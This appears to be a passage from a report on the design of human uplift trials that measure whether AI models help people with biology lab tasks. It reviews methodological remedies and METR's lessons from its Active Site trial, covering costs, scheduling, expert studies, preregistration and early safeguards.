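|---|---|---|
| Shared libraries of tasks | Comparisons between studies, and the cost of designing each one | Attack routes that the library leaves out |
| Agreed control groups and baselines | Confusion about what a model is compared with | The choice between total and marginal risk |
| Measuring or teaching AI skills | Confusion between weak models and weak users | How skilled people will be in a few years |
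| Fixed versions of models | Changes to a model during a study | Results that go out of date afterwards |
| Restricted devices, separate groups and an amnesty for cheating | Hidden AI use and shared tips | The difference between a controlled trial and real life |
| Studying staggered product launches | The cost of recruiting participants | Rare and malicious uses |
| AI agents as pilot participants | Faulty instructions and on-screen tasks | How hard the physical work is for a person |
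| Further analysis of records | Understanding of why people fail | Too few participants |
| Different levels of access to results | Outside review of sensitive studies | The public's dependence on the reviewers |

Fixed model versions and restricted devices are the easiest to justify, because they solve well-defined problems and developers or researchers can provide them now. Shared tasks could be more useful in the long run, because if different teams used the same task every year, they could see whether newer models helped people more. Anthropic's small protocol trials could not show this reliably. The organisers would have to keep the tasks out of training data and replace any that became too easy.

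Analysing records has already proved useful in the cloning task, and it gives large trials some of the detailed description that Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted from small trials. Staggered launches seem much less promising for biological risk because they suit ordinary products with many users. Few customers will attempt a relevant laboratory task, and developers should not let them attempt a dangerous one.

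One interviewee described an ambiguity that better methods would not remove. A study may be meant to measure how well people use a model now, or to predict how well they will use it after several years of practice. Developers often care about the second but commission studies of the first. Training participants for longer would help, though nobody can be sure what future users will learn.

METR draws five lessons from the Active Site trial. The first is that long studies do not fit between a model's training and its release, so researchers should run them on a regular schedule, such as twice a year, and use them to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each new model. This division of labour is sensible and close to what the Los Alamos group proposed. But a regular schedule would not make any single result arrive sooner, so faster analysis also matters. METR acknowledges that the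 approach works only for releases that developers can reverse, which excludes models whose weights have been published.

METR's second lesson is that skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation, are scarcer than money. With permanent teams, each new study would not have to start from scratch. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for leading biology benchmarks, from an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test to $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But money could become a larger constraint if researchers want to detect moderate effects. A trial with 300 people in each group would cost up to about $7.5 million if costs grew in proportion to its size, but probably less because many costs are fixed.

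The third lesson is to begin designing studies of expert uplift, which METR expects to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define for new research, and the work needs closer oversight. In one promising design, each expert would do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without. Comparing each expert's two results avoids the problem that experts' skills vary widely, for example between a recent graduate and a professor. This design would need fewer people, but the tasks would have to be equally difficult, and experts who used the model first could apply what they learned from it to the second task.

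METR's fourth lesson is that trials have weaknesses and should not replace other evidence. It recommends publishing methods openly and recording predictions in advance, as Parry and colleagues did for the Active Site trial. Recorded predictions help readers judge how surprising a result is and make it harder for people to claim afterwards that they expected it, but they don't help establish whether a laboratory task resembles a real attack. Paskov and colleagues similarly advise governments to rely on several studies with different designs, which is useful only if the studies do not share the same flaw. For example, if every trial used harmless organisms, it would remain unclear whether the results apply to dangerous ones.

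The last lesson is that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, and decide beforehand which results would require their use. Filters take months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to reduce how many legitimate questions they block. This would make a late measurement of uplift less dangerous, though it would not improve the measurement itself. This lesson is probably the most useful of the five in the short term, because developers can act on it without knowing who is right about tacit knowledge.
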